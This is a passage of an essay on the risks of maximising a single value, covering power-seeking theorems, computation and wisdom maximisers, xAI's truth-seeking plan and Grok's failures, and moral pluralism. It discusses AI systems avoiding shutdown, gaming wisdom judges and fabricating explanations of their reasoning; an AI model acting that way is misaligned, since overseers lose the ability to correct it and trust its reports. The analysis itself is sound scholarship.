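The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that such results fall well short of predicting a catastrophe. One difficulty is that the table counts possible goals, but training does not pick a goal at random. Developers who reward a machine for switching off on request are aiming for a small share of those goals, and we can't infer how often they will miss from the number of other goals. Another difficulty is that "power" in the theorems means roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes, so a machine could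 prefer staying on to switching off without having any reason to disempower humanity.

Another model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), comes closer to Minsky's story. Its agent doesn't care what happens in one region of the universe, and takes resources from there to use elsewhere, but only if it gains more than it uses up in taking them. If people live in that region and can defend it, or would trade on good terms, the agent may gain more by leaving them alone. The two sides disagree largely about whether a real AI would face opposition too weak to deter it.

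Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) reply to the objection about training. They consider only goals that fit the rewards a machine received in training, and show that under some simplifying assumptions the machine will still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, a machine that always obeyed the off switch in a laboratory might have learned to obey people or only to obey that particular switch, since both goals fit its training. This is an improvement, but the result still assumes that the machine's goal is picked at random from those that fit, whereas training may strongly favour some over others. Turner has since worried that the 2021 paper misleads people about what trained systems will do.

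In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list of means by asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would choose. Gallow found a tendency to preserve those desires and to keep choices open, but no general tendency to acquire resources.

Someone can fear Minsky's machine without relying on the theorems. They need only claim that developers might one day build a single very capable agent with an unlimited goal, which could happen even if most goals aren't dangerous. This claim is far easier to believe than a law about nearly all agents, but the probability of disaster then depends on how developers train their systems and how much power they give them.

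### A universe of counters

So far, computation has only been useful as a means to other ends. Someone who valued it for its own sake, and wanted the universe to contain as much of it as possible, could fill the universe with machines that add one to a number over and over, forever. By that standard, the result would be better than a universe with slightly less computation in which people used their computers to treat diseases and write to their friends.

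A supporter would probably object that counting is the wrong kind of computation. But every way of ruling it out brings in another value. If the computation has to be useful, it must be useful to someone, and their welfare becomes the goal. If it has to be complex, the machines can run endless complicated programs chosen for no reason. If it has to amount to thinking, the supporter really values minds.

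Many philosophers believe that the right kind of computation would be conscious. If they are right, more computing power makes room for more minds, which is the most plausible defence of maximising computation. But the total amount of computation is a bad proxy for how well those minds' lives go, because a trillion happy minds could use exactly as much as a trillion miserable ones, or as the counters. A maximiser might also give conscious minds less computation than they need if it could raise the total faster with simpler machines.

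Computation without experience is harder to judge when it produces something people admire, as in Yudkowsky's future of discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake may think that machines proving theorems after everyone has died would be better than an empty universe, though it is odd to call a proof knowledge if nobody will ever know it.

Mathematicians already have a mild version of this problem, because computers finished checking the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before mathematicians had got most of what they wanted from it. Alpöge's written drafts run to more than 250,000 pages, and the magazine report that Torres summarises predicted that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people prize such problems partly because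 a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between old ones. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked all 175,187 files of the proof and began a 265-page guide for human readers, which still leaves thirteen of its steps unproved.

### No point at which to stop

A town needs a limited amount of computing to run its clinic and forecast its floods. Someone who wants computation for its own sake has no such stopping point, and the physical limits on computation are extremely distant.

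In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit, a single 0 or 1. Before the computer erases it, the bit could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses, which is k ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At temperature T, the computer must therefore release at least this much heat:

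E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a civilisation that captured all of it could erase about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits every second. Today's computers are far less efficient. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, uses a little less than a trillionth of a joule for each arithmetic operation. That is about 250 million times the minimum for one bit, although each operation erases many bits.

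Adding one to a binary number changes two bits on average. If each change requires erasing one bit, and the Sun keeps its present brightness for another five billion years, all the energy it emits in that time could power a single count up to about 10⁶⁴. The result would be a 65-digit number, which could fit on one line of paper.

A computation maximiser would not stop at 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, so computers at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits as computers at 300 kelvin with the same power. But a surface at 30 kelvin gives off only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre, so the machine would need 10,000 times the area to get rid of the Sun's energy. A shell around the Sun at 300 kelvin would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 30 kelvin, the radius would be about 170 times that distance, far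 beyond Neptune. The maximiser would have a use for every planet as building material, and could then build around another star.

Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković (2017) argued that a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible should save its energy until the universe had cooled, when it could perform up to 10³⁰ times as much. Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel (2019) objected that a civilisation can already pass its entropy to things other than the background radiation of space, so it would gain nothing by waiting. Neither argument depends on whether anyone would be alive to benefit from the computation.

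Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Bennett showed that a computer can in principle run any program without erasing its intermediate results. Someone maximising computation must therefore decide whether to count operations or erasures, just as the energy maximiser had to choose between efficiency and power.

### Data centres and leaderboards

People use only a tiny amount of computation by comparison. The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Roughly doubling in five years would be fast enough to strain some local grids. Yet the 2025 figure is only about 0.3% of the energy that people use worldwide, and the Sun gives out roughly seven quadrillion times as much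 power as the data centres used.

Rising market demand for computing is different from maximising it. Companies buy computing because they expect it to earn or save more than it costs, and most would buy less if the price doubled. A computation maximiser would give up something else to keep buying. Data centres can still do harm, for instance by raising their neighbours' electricity bills, but costs that the buyers don't have to pay can explain this without supposing that anyone wants unlimited computation.

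Some companies have come closer to treating computation as a goal by using it to judge their staff. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said he would be deeply alarmed if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that produce those tokens, so he had a financial interest in the idea. At Meta, an employee set up a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used. Goodhart's law applies here too, since an engineer can climb a leaderboard by leaving an AI agent running all night on a pointless task. This would be a small version of the universe of counters, although neither company cared only about token use.

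When Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX took over the AI company xAI in February 2026, Musk described a plan for a million satellites that would serve as orbital data centres, as a first step towards using all the power of the Sun. He also spoke of making a "sentient sun" to understand the universe and carry consciousness to the stars. By that description, computation is a means, and understanding and consciousness are the final values. The announcement did not specify how much computation would be enough to achieve them.

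## Wisdom as the thing to maximise

Understanding seems safer to maximise than computation, and wisdom seems safer still. A wise person would ask what the electricity was for, which the electricity council never did. A wise agent should also notice when it has gone far enough. But whether wisdom is safe to maximise depends on what the word means, and the people who hope to build wise AI disagree about that.

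### What people mean by wisdom

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* defined wisdom for the entrants as thinking or planning that is "good at avoiding large-scale errors". A plan can be clever without being wise in this sense, because each step may follow well from the last while the planner forgets the plan's purpose and ends up working against it.

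*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that are hard to solve by calculation, because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or finding the best answer would take more computing than anyone has. People use rules of thumb for such problems, but these can conflict, as "he who hesitates is lost" does with "look before you leap". Wise people therefore need *metacognition*, or thinking about their own thinking, to tell which rule suits the case. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. She has to recognise what she doesn't know, judge whether his knowledge applies to this patient, and be willing to defer to him.

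Other definitions concern what someone wants as well as how well they think. Some people define wisdom as having good goals. *If intelligence is about achieving complex goals -- what is wisdom?* (2009) associates it with broader and longer-term goals that extend to other minds and even the cosmos. The forum post *Intelligence vs Wisdom* defines it as achieving as many goals as possible, including other people's. By that standard, a paperclip maximiser has very little wisdom because it can achieve only one goal.

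### Too narrow or too broad

Anyone who wants to maximise wisdom has to define it. A definition narrow enough to make wisdom measurable is a proxy, and an agent can score well on it without being wise. Preventing this in every case requires a definition that covers everything people care about, so whoever writes it still has to specify human values.

Suppose the electricity council sets up an AI adviser and judges it by how few large-scale errors follow from its advice. The adviser can get a perfect score by opposing every proposal, which would keep the town from building a dam that bursts but also from building a hospital. The council could count missed opportunities as errors too, but then it would have to decide which ones were serious. To decide whether keeping a park instead of expanding a clinic was a large-scale error, the council would need to know how much parks and clinics matter,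 and it had hoped to learn that from a wise adviser.

The essayist Paul Graham, quoted in *Wisdom vs. Intelligence*, offers a definition that sounds easier to measure. A wise person gets good results on average across all situations, while a smart person does spectacularly well in a few. But suppose a cautious strategy scores 6 in each of ten situations, and a reckless one scores 1 in nine of them and 60 in the tenth. The reckless strategy has the higher average, 6.9. Graham himself points out that there is no limit to how well people can do in work that involves inventing new things, so a few huge successes can outweigh many failures, and a maximiser of average results would gamble on them.

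Goals are also hard to count, and one reader of the post *Intelligence vs Wisdom* compared the task to "counting clouds". Learning French might be one goal or several thousand, one for each word, and an agent that wanted a high count could create beings with millions of easy goals. *Intelligence vs Wisdom* calls for goals that are diverse as well as numerous, but diverse goals can conflict, as an arsonist's and a homeowner's do. The same reader complained that the post had only redefined wisdom as whatever makes AI safe.

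The psychologist Igor Grossmann, who helped lead the work by Johnson and colleagues, accepts that wisdom has seemed too philosophical to formalise. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, he proposes breaking it into specific strategies that researchers can test for, such as intellectual humility, seeking out other perspectives and adapting to context. But a successful fraudster needs all three, since he has to know what he doesn't know, see things as his victims do, and adapt his story to each one. Johnson and colleagues agree that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom, and that most theories also include concern for others. Adding that concern brings back the question of what is good for people.

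In *Aligning AI by Optimizing for Wisdom*, Mckernon and Shovelain try to combine the two approaches. They call an agent wise if it is consistent, meaning that its evidence fits its environment, its beliefs fit its evidence and values, its plans fit its beliefs, its actions fit its plans, and its values fit humanity's. They recognise that an evil genius could do well on everything except the last of these, so they give it the most weight.

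In a rough calculation that counts the chain's six links equally, the evil genius fails only the link with humanity's values and scores 5 out of 6, while a kind but muddled person who has that link but fails on three others scores 3. To rank the kind person higher, the link with humanity's values has to count more than three times as much as any other. Mckernon and Shovelain accept that once an agent is consistent in every other way, making it wiser just means bringing its values closer to people's. Nearly all the difficulty then lies in that one link. Improving the other links first could be dangerous, because it would make an agent with bad values more effective.

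### Three agents that maximise wisdom

An agent that wants to maximise its own wisdom has a reason to put off everything else. Imagine an adviser that will run for 50 years. Each year of study adds one unit of wisdom, and each year of work does one unit of good for every unit of wisdom the adviser has. If it studies for t years and works for the rest, it does t × (50 − t) units of good.

| Years of study | Wisdom at the end | Total good done |
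|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 225 |
| 25 | 25 | 625 |
| 40 | 40 | 400 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |

Suppose an adviser has 50 years to divide between studying and helping people, and the value of its help each year is proportional to how long it has studied. If it wanted to help people as much as possible, it would stop studying after 25 years. If it wanted only to be wise, it would study for all 50 and help nobody. People gain much of their wisdom by doing things, though, so the second adviser might act after all, but it would choose the most instructive work over the most useful. For example, a doctor with this goal would study one baffling fever and leave a hundred patients with broken arms untreated.

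An adviser whose goal is to maximise wisdom would keep studying forever, even after it became wise. It would probably see that this was foolish, but it would carry on because its goal is to have wisdom, not to act wisely. Someone who wants an agent to act wisely should not give it the goal of maximising wisdom.

Another agent might want as much wisdom in the world as possible, including other people's. Many people say they learned the most from illness, failure or grief. If the agent found that they were right, it could arrange more of all three, spaced out so that people had time to reflect. Hardship can also leave people bitter or afraid, so the agent might find that good teachers and novels work better. But people would be safe only while the kinder methods also taught more. If a famine produced slightly more wisdom than a library, the agent would choose the famine. It could also raise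 the average by removing the least wise people, or raise the total by creating ever more people, however miserable they were.

Both of these agents need some way to measure wisdom, which in practice probably means asking judges. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving an AI system detailed dilemmas like those psychologists use to test people. Human raters would score its reasoning against criteria set in advance, and other AI models could take over the scoring if their scores agreed with the humans'. An agent that maximised this score would be open to ordinary proxy failure. For example, it might learn that judges like modest, balanced answers, and then give one when a town asks whether to evacuate before a flood, even if the town clearly should.

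Bad advice about wisdom also takes a long time to detect. A council can find out within a year that its electricity figures are wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a mother persuades her quarrelling children to compromise over money for the sake of their relationship, and it could take decades to find out whether she was right.

Because an answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons, Johnson and colleagues suggest asking the AI for its strategy as well as its answer, and rewarding it only if both are right. This would make cheating harder, but judges would see only the strategy that the AI reported, and their paper cites evidence that language models often make up explanations of their own reasoning. In the comments on *Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI*, a reader suggests training AI to imitate wise people instead. The worry is that the AI would learn to say what we expect wise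 people to say, so the discussion ends with a proposal to involve the wise people themselves.

### The case for wise AI

Johnson and colleagues want AI to reason wisely because they doubt that developers can choose the right values for it. They do not want anyone to maximise wisdom. People disagree, for instance, about whether a chatbot should just give accurate information or should also avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Today's values may also be mistaken, and building them into powerful machines could hold back moral progress. Johnson and colleagues therefore propose teaching AI good ways of reasoning, such as a bias against any action that might be harmful by one of several conflicting standards. Someone would still have to choose those standards, because almost every action, including refusing to act, is harmful by someone's standard.

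The paper also cites evidence that people who reason wisely care more about the common good. This encouraging finding may not carry over to machines. The paper suggests that cooperation often benefits even selfish people, because they deal with the same partners repeatedly and need a good reputation. An AI that could achieve its goals without help would not have that reason to cooperate. The paper ends by saying that wise AI must surely be better than foolish AI. This is hard to dispute if wisdom includes good aims. But if it means only good judgement, wisdom would make an AI with bad aims more harmful, just as it would a burglar.

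Leong, in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to aim for runaway growth in wisdom, ideally in a group of cooperating organisations whose staff work with AI. Wiser people are better at recognising good advice and at noticing which assumptions to question, so each gain in wisdom would make the next one easier. Leong prefers this to the *intelligence explosion* that leading AI companies hope for, in which AI gets better and better at improving AI. Leong thinks an intelligence explosion would probably end in catastrophe, because powerful AI would spread and would favour reckless people, who race ahead while responsible people take time to work out what to do.

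Leong expects this technology to favour responsible people, because reckless people are less likely to want it, would need some wisdom to start the process, and might become less reckless if they succeeded. It might also work with fairly weak AI models, since many wise people are not exceptionally clever. Leong concedes that the success of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 made that less likely.

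Leong deliberately leaves wisdom undefined and invites readers to use their own definitions. That is reasonable at an early stage, but the argument about growth depends on the definition. People with a slightly mistaken idea of good advice will choose advisers who share the mistake, and may feel wiser each time those advisers agree with them, as members of a cult often do. Leong thinks the founders mainly need to be open-minded enough to escape such traps. Even so, this feedback could make a group more confident as easily as it makes them wiser. The plan keeps people involved, which makes it very different from releasing a maximiser, and its success would depend on how well AI can improve human judgement.

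### Would a superintelligence be wise anyway?

*The Superwisdom Thesis* argues that every sufficiently intelligent machine will inevitably develop wisdom. If so, nobody would need to specify it. Some arrangements work better than others, regardless of who observes them. For example, hexagonal cells enclose a given area with less wall than square ones. The essay defines intelligence as the ability to recognise such patterns, and argues that a mind cannot have this ability in geometry but lack it in ethics. It concludes that a superintelligence would recognise the objective value of human beings and preserve them.

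Hexagons need about 7% less wall than squares, not the 15% the essay claims. More importantly, a builder can use geometry to work out how to save material, but not to decide what to build. A paperclip maximiser would find the most efficient way to pack paperclips and then fill the whole Earth with them. Plenty of people are excellent at geometry and terrible at ethics, or the reverse, which undermines the essay's argument that the two go together because separate abilities would be wasteful.

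The essay also judges value by whether something creates, sustains or improves complex systems. A malaria parasite seems to pass this test, since it has evolved a life cycle that runs through two very different hosts. The essay also warns that human control could preserve our limitations in a far more powerful machine. This undermines its own conclusion, because if that can happen, a superintelligence is not bound to become wise.

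The opposing view is the *orthogonality thesis*, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A chess engine, for example, scores positions and searches for moves that lead to high scores. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search becomes just as good at finding ways to lose, so skill at searching doesn't determine the goal. Similarly, one reader of *Intelligence vs Wisdom* replied that a paperclip maximiser need not be stupid or short-sighted, since it might understand exactly what people want and not care.

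The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, so the goals they develop are far from random. This gives some hope that very capable models will be decent, but the hope comes from how they are trained rather than from their intelligence.

The orthogonality thesis also applies to wisdom if wisdom means avoiding large-scale errors, because a tyrant can avoid every error that would threaten his rule. If wisdom includes good goals, then by definition nobody can be both wise and evil, but this doesn't help a developer build a machine with good goals. *Finding the Wisdom to Build Safe AI* accepts both orthogonality and the power of Goodhart's law, and still holds that wise AI is our best chance. But it admits to having no method for building wise AI, partly because it has no settled account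 of what wisdom is.

### Advice that is hard to check

*Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'*, an entry in the AI Impacts competition, argues that wisdom would make an AI system harder to supervise. It defines wisdom as the ability to form good views about important topics by intuition. The essay compares wisdom to one part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. That part quickly picks out promising moves, and a separate part works through what might happen after each. The first part can list the moves it rates highly but can't explain why it chose them.

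The essay argues that, until people have good grounds to trust AI, they should prefer a machine like the philosopher Peter Singer, who works out the consequences of widely shared moral intuitions step by step, to one like the Dalai Lama, whose insights they would have to take on faith. This matters even more for an AI that maximises a wisdom score, because vague, profound-sounding advice is the easiest way for it to impress its judges without being right.

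When an AI explains its reasoning, a reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the stated reasons, which is impossible with a bare intuition. The explanation can still mislead, since the AI may have reached its conclusion another way. People can come to trust intuitions that have a good record. For example, a hospital can find out within days whether a nurse who senses that patients are in danger is usually right. But decisions about war or the future of AI, for which people most want wisdom, are too rare for an adviser to build up such a record.

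### Truth as the only goal

Truth seems easier to define than wisdom. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He offered this as an alternative to programming morality into AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He thought such an AI would be on our side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not-humanity" (quoted in Dezeen).

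An AI can seek truth in at least two ways. It can avoid saying anything false, which restricts how it pursues its other goals and rarely harms anyone. Or it can try to learn as much as possible. Musk's argument that humanity is interesting concerns the second, which is much more dangerous.

*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have built colonies of happy, healthy rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to harsher experiments. These are only possibilities. Musk could answer that free people are more interesting than captive ones, but our safety would then depend on the AI continuing to agree with him.

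The essay also points out that maximising a formal definition of curiosity could have perverse results. An AI that wants complete knowledge of the solar system could empty it, leaving nothing to learn. An AI drawn to complexity might prefer random noise to people. By the standard measure of information, random letters carry 4.7 bits each, while letters in English text carry about one, so an AI that wanted to read the most informative books would fill every library with random letters. An AI that counted truths could list sums forever, like the machines in the universe of counters.

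If an AI is told to seek interesting truths, someone has to specify what is interesting, which *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues is as hard as specifying what is good. A child who loves dinosaurs may be bored by history, and most people care more about gossip than about the chemistry of carbon. Developers would have to reconcile everyone's interests, turn the result into a training objective, and make sure the AI adopted it, just as they would to align an AI with human values in general. Even an AI that shared our curiosity perfectly might keep poverty going to see what desperate people do, because people find conflict more interesting than harmony, at least in fiction.

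*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal. Keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient use of resources for discovering truths. The supplement also argues that nobody knows how to make an AI care about truth.

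### What has happened to Grok

xAI's chatbot, Grok, provides some evidence for that second argument. In July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". According to If Anyone Builds It, xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. The company also had to tell it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said about controversial topics, because it was using their opinions to form its own.

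These failures show that xAI could not reliably get even a chatbot to stick to well-supported claims. They give little evidence of what a real truth maximiser would do, because Grok was not one. xAI trained it as a commercial product to answer users, and added instructions about tone and politics.

Musk has continued to defend the general idea. In *Musk, Grok, and "rigorous adherence to truth"*, Marcus quotes him as saying that rigorous adherence to truth is the only way to build safe AI. Marcus then asked Grok about Musk's own record, and its answer described a "casual disregard for vetting". A chatbot's output about its owner is weak evidence about him, but the exchange illustrates why training an AI to seek truth is difficult in practice, because whoever trains it also has to decide which sources it should treat as reliable.

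The company's safety record has also drawn criticism. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasts that release with Musk's warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, discusses a report in The Information that Musk told staff in August 2026 that AI would inevitably become impossible to control, and that his company therefore had to build it first. Landymore objects that being first is no help if nobody can control the result. It could help if the first builder gave the AI better goals than rivals would, but those goals would have to be right from the start, and people's safety would depend entirely on the goal "seek the truth".

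*New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, December 2026) reported that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the defendants ignored warnings from staff. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are correct, the harm has little to do with truth, because the children would still be victims even if every image were labelled as fake.

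Musk has also added to his list of values, naming three in a conversation with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that Particle.news' *Musk Says AI Must Pursue Truth, Beauty and Curiosity to Stay Safe* summarises. According to Quotewise, he said that truth will keep AI from going insane, curiosity will make it foster humanity, and a sense of beauty will make the future great. Three values are better than one, but holding all three doesn't prevent harm. A Victorian butterfly collector recorded each specimen accurately, wanted to know everything about it and thought it beautiful, but still killed it with cyanide to pin it to a board.

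## Whether the right single value would be safe to maximise

Someone who believes in maximising could reply that the butterfly collector had the wrong values. If he had cared enough about butterflies, he would have sketched them alive. Likewise, the electricity council should have taken the valley into account. Suppose, then, that a council knows the only thing that matters, V. It can measure V perfectly and always picks the plan that produces the most of it.

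There is a simple argument that nothing can go wrong if the council maximises the right value. If V is all that matters, the outcome with the most V is the best one. Any plan that would have left the town better off would have produced more V, so the council would have picked it. Any avoidable harm therefore shows that V was the wrong value. Cross and colleagues use this reasoning in one of their proofs to rule out a catastrophe when an agent's scores match people's exactly.

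The argument is valid, but it assumes that there is a single V, that the right thing to do is whatever brings about the best outcome, and that the council knows what each plan will lead to.

### Whether only one thing matters

*Value monism* is the view that there is one final value, and *value pluralism* is the view that there are several. The best-known defence of pluralism is Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Berlin argued that people value liberty, equality, justice and happiness for their own sake, and that these conflict even in a well-run society. A government may be right to restrict liberty to reduce poverty, but people still lose some liberty, and the reduction in poverty does not restore it. For a monist, the exchange is more like swapping a ten-pound note for a twenty. Berlin thought monism dangerous because people who believe in one final solution may think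 no sacrifice is too great to reach it.

Monists answer that trade-offs need a common scale. Suppose a council must divide a million pounds between a clinic and a park. To do this sensibly, it must judge whether a certain gain in health is worth more than a certain amount of parkland. Monists conclude that health and parkland must both contain some amount of the same thing, and that this is what really matters.

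That conclusion goes too far. If the council's choices are consistent, a mathematician can give each plan a number so that the council always picks the plan with the highest number. But the number only summarises how the council ranks its plans, and isn't something people want in addition to health and parkland. The content-ranking system had such a number, the sum of four attributes, and its designers still cared about four different things. A pluralist can therefore maximise a total score, as long as it includes everything she values.

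Some pluralists also deny that every pair of options can be ranked. Suppose the councillors cannot decide between restoring a theatre and building a playground. If the two projects were exactly equal in value, adding one bench to the playground would make it the better choice. If the councillors still cannot decide after adding the bench, perhaps neither project is better and they are not equal. A monist can reply that one project is better and the councillors just don't know which. If the pluralist is right, though, there may be no highest score to aim for. The council could still follow a milder rule than maximising, by rejecting any plan that is clearly worse than another and choosing freely among the rest.

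Pluralism is therefore a strong objection to maximising energy or computation, and a much weaker one to maximising a broad total.

### What may be done to a person

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that even the best outcome does not settle what we may do to someone to reach it. He treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit how people may pursue their goals. In one of his examples, a mob angered by a crime is killing people and setting fires in part of a town. Punishing someone for the crime would calm the mob, but the only person available is innocent. An official trying to minimise violations of rights would punish him, because one violation is fewer than many, while an official who treated the innocent person's rights as a side constraint would refuse.

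Giving rights a heavy weight in V does not produce the same refusal. Suppose each violation counts as a loss of a million units, and punishing one innocent person would prevent ten other violations. Punishing him then saves a net nine million units, and a heavier weight only strengthens the case for punishing him. The official could instead give special weight to not violating rights herself, but then each person would be maximising a different V.

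Nozick also imagined a *utility monster*, a creature that gets far more happiness from any resource than people do. Suppose a town has 1,000 people and 1,000 loaves. Each person would gain ten units of happiness from a loaf, counting everything they would lose by starving. The monster gains 100 units from every loaf, however many it has eaten. Giving each person a loaf produces 10,000 units and giving the monster all the loaves produces 100,000, so a council that maximised total happiness would feed the monster and let the people starve.

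The philosopher Derek Parfit replied that nobody can really imagine a life as good as the monster's, so our horror at the story may not be a reliable guide. A maximiser could also say that total happiness was the wrong value, and that V should give more weight to the happiness of people who are badly off. With enough extra weight, the townspeople would get their bread. But a maximiser can respond to any bad result by saying that V was the wrong value. That makes the original argument impossible to refute, and also nearly useless for deciding whether a particular V is safe, since people may find out that it was wrong only after the harm is done.

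Side constraints have drawbacks too. The official who refuses to punish an innocent man lets more innocent people die, and if violating rights is so bad, it is hard to explain why she shouldn't prevent as many violations as she can. Nozick answered that people lead separate lives. The man she would punish gets nothing in return when others survive, and no larger being called society suffers his loss and enjoys their gain. Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when the alternative is a catastrophe. If any side constraints exist, a council with a perfect V will sometimes do wrong while bringing about the best outcome.

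### Not knowing which value is right

Nobody is in this council's position. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky writes that effective altruists want to do the most good but disagree about what that means. Some think that the more people live in the distant future, the better. Others think that more people would make the future worse, partly because some of them might suffer terribly. If both groups pursued their aims without limit, each would see the other's success as a disaster. In practice they try to cooperate, and Karnofsky thinks this is largely because they are reasonable people with mixed values.

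A commenter on the essay agrees that uncertainty favours moderation, but thinks people already face plenty of pressure to be moderate. They want to be liked, live normal lives and avoid looking strange, so they may need reminding why doing more good matters. That seems fair as a description of people, but it would not reassure anyone about an agent that did not care what others thought of it.

Someone unsure which moral theory is right could score each option under every theory, weight the scores by her confidence in each theory, and pick the option with the highest average. Suppose she is 99% confident in a theory under which keeping a promise scores 10 and breaking it scores 0, and 1% confident in one under which keeping it scores 0 and breaking it scores 2,000. Keeping the promise averages 9.9 and breaking it averages 20, so she breaks it because of a theory she thinks is almost certainly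 false.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proves that this method is systematically open to such takeovers. Using the median score instead of the average avoids them completely. In the example, the median is 10 for keeping the promise and 0 for breaking it. But using the median can also mean ignoring warnings that deserve attention. If she were 60% confident that an act was slightly good and 40% confident that it was monstrous, the median would favour doing it.

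### Double or nothing

Averages cause trouble even for someone who has no doubts about V. A council's plan can turn out in more than one way. The usual way to maximise under uncertainty is to choose the plan with the highest *expected value*, found by multiplying each possible outcome's value by its probability and adding the results.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen tested this idea on Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried described himself as a follower of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that we should maximise total happiness. He felt "very strongly" that such a follower should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth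 and a 49% chance of losing everything.

Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths could never interact, because otherwise people from one might have settled the other anyway. He also asked how anyone could know that the offer was real. Otherwise, he did not object to the game. Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, as in the St Petersburg paradox, where a coin-tossing game has an infinite expected prize although nearly every player wins very little. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

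| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1 in 418 trillion | 1,126 trillion | 2.69 |

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22 times its starting value, but the chance that anyone is left is 0.12%. Planning one more round always raises the expected number, so there is no best point to stop. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything, on average after about two rounds.

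The simple argument for maximising V was that doing so would lead to the best possible outcome. It fails here because someone who maximises expected value will probably end up with the worst one. This happens even though nothing is wrong with V, since a second Earth full of happy people would be good and the player counts it correctly.

Someone can refuse to play and still think that a second Earth is as valuable as the first. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, explains that the standard axioms of rational choice allow people to be cautious, and do not require them to maximise the expected number of lives saved, even if every life counts equally. A player needs very little caution to refuse the first round. She will refuse if she gives the prospect of a second Earth less than 96% of the weight she gives the first. But the axioms also allow someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving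 ten lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000, which Tarsney thinks is clearly a mistake. He wants a theory that recommends maximising expected value in ordinary cases like that one, but not in extreme ones.

Defenders of expected value often say that it pays off in the long run, which is true when many bets are made separately. Suppose a million towns each play one round separately. About 510,000 will double and 490,000 will disappear, so the total will almost certainly rise by about 2%. If someone stakes all the towns on one coin toss, there is a 49% chance of losing everything, with no later rounds in which to recover. Even separate bets are terrible for the people in the 490,000 lost towns, who gain nothing when other towns double. This is Nozick's point about separate lives.

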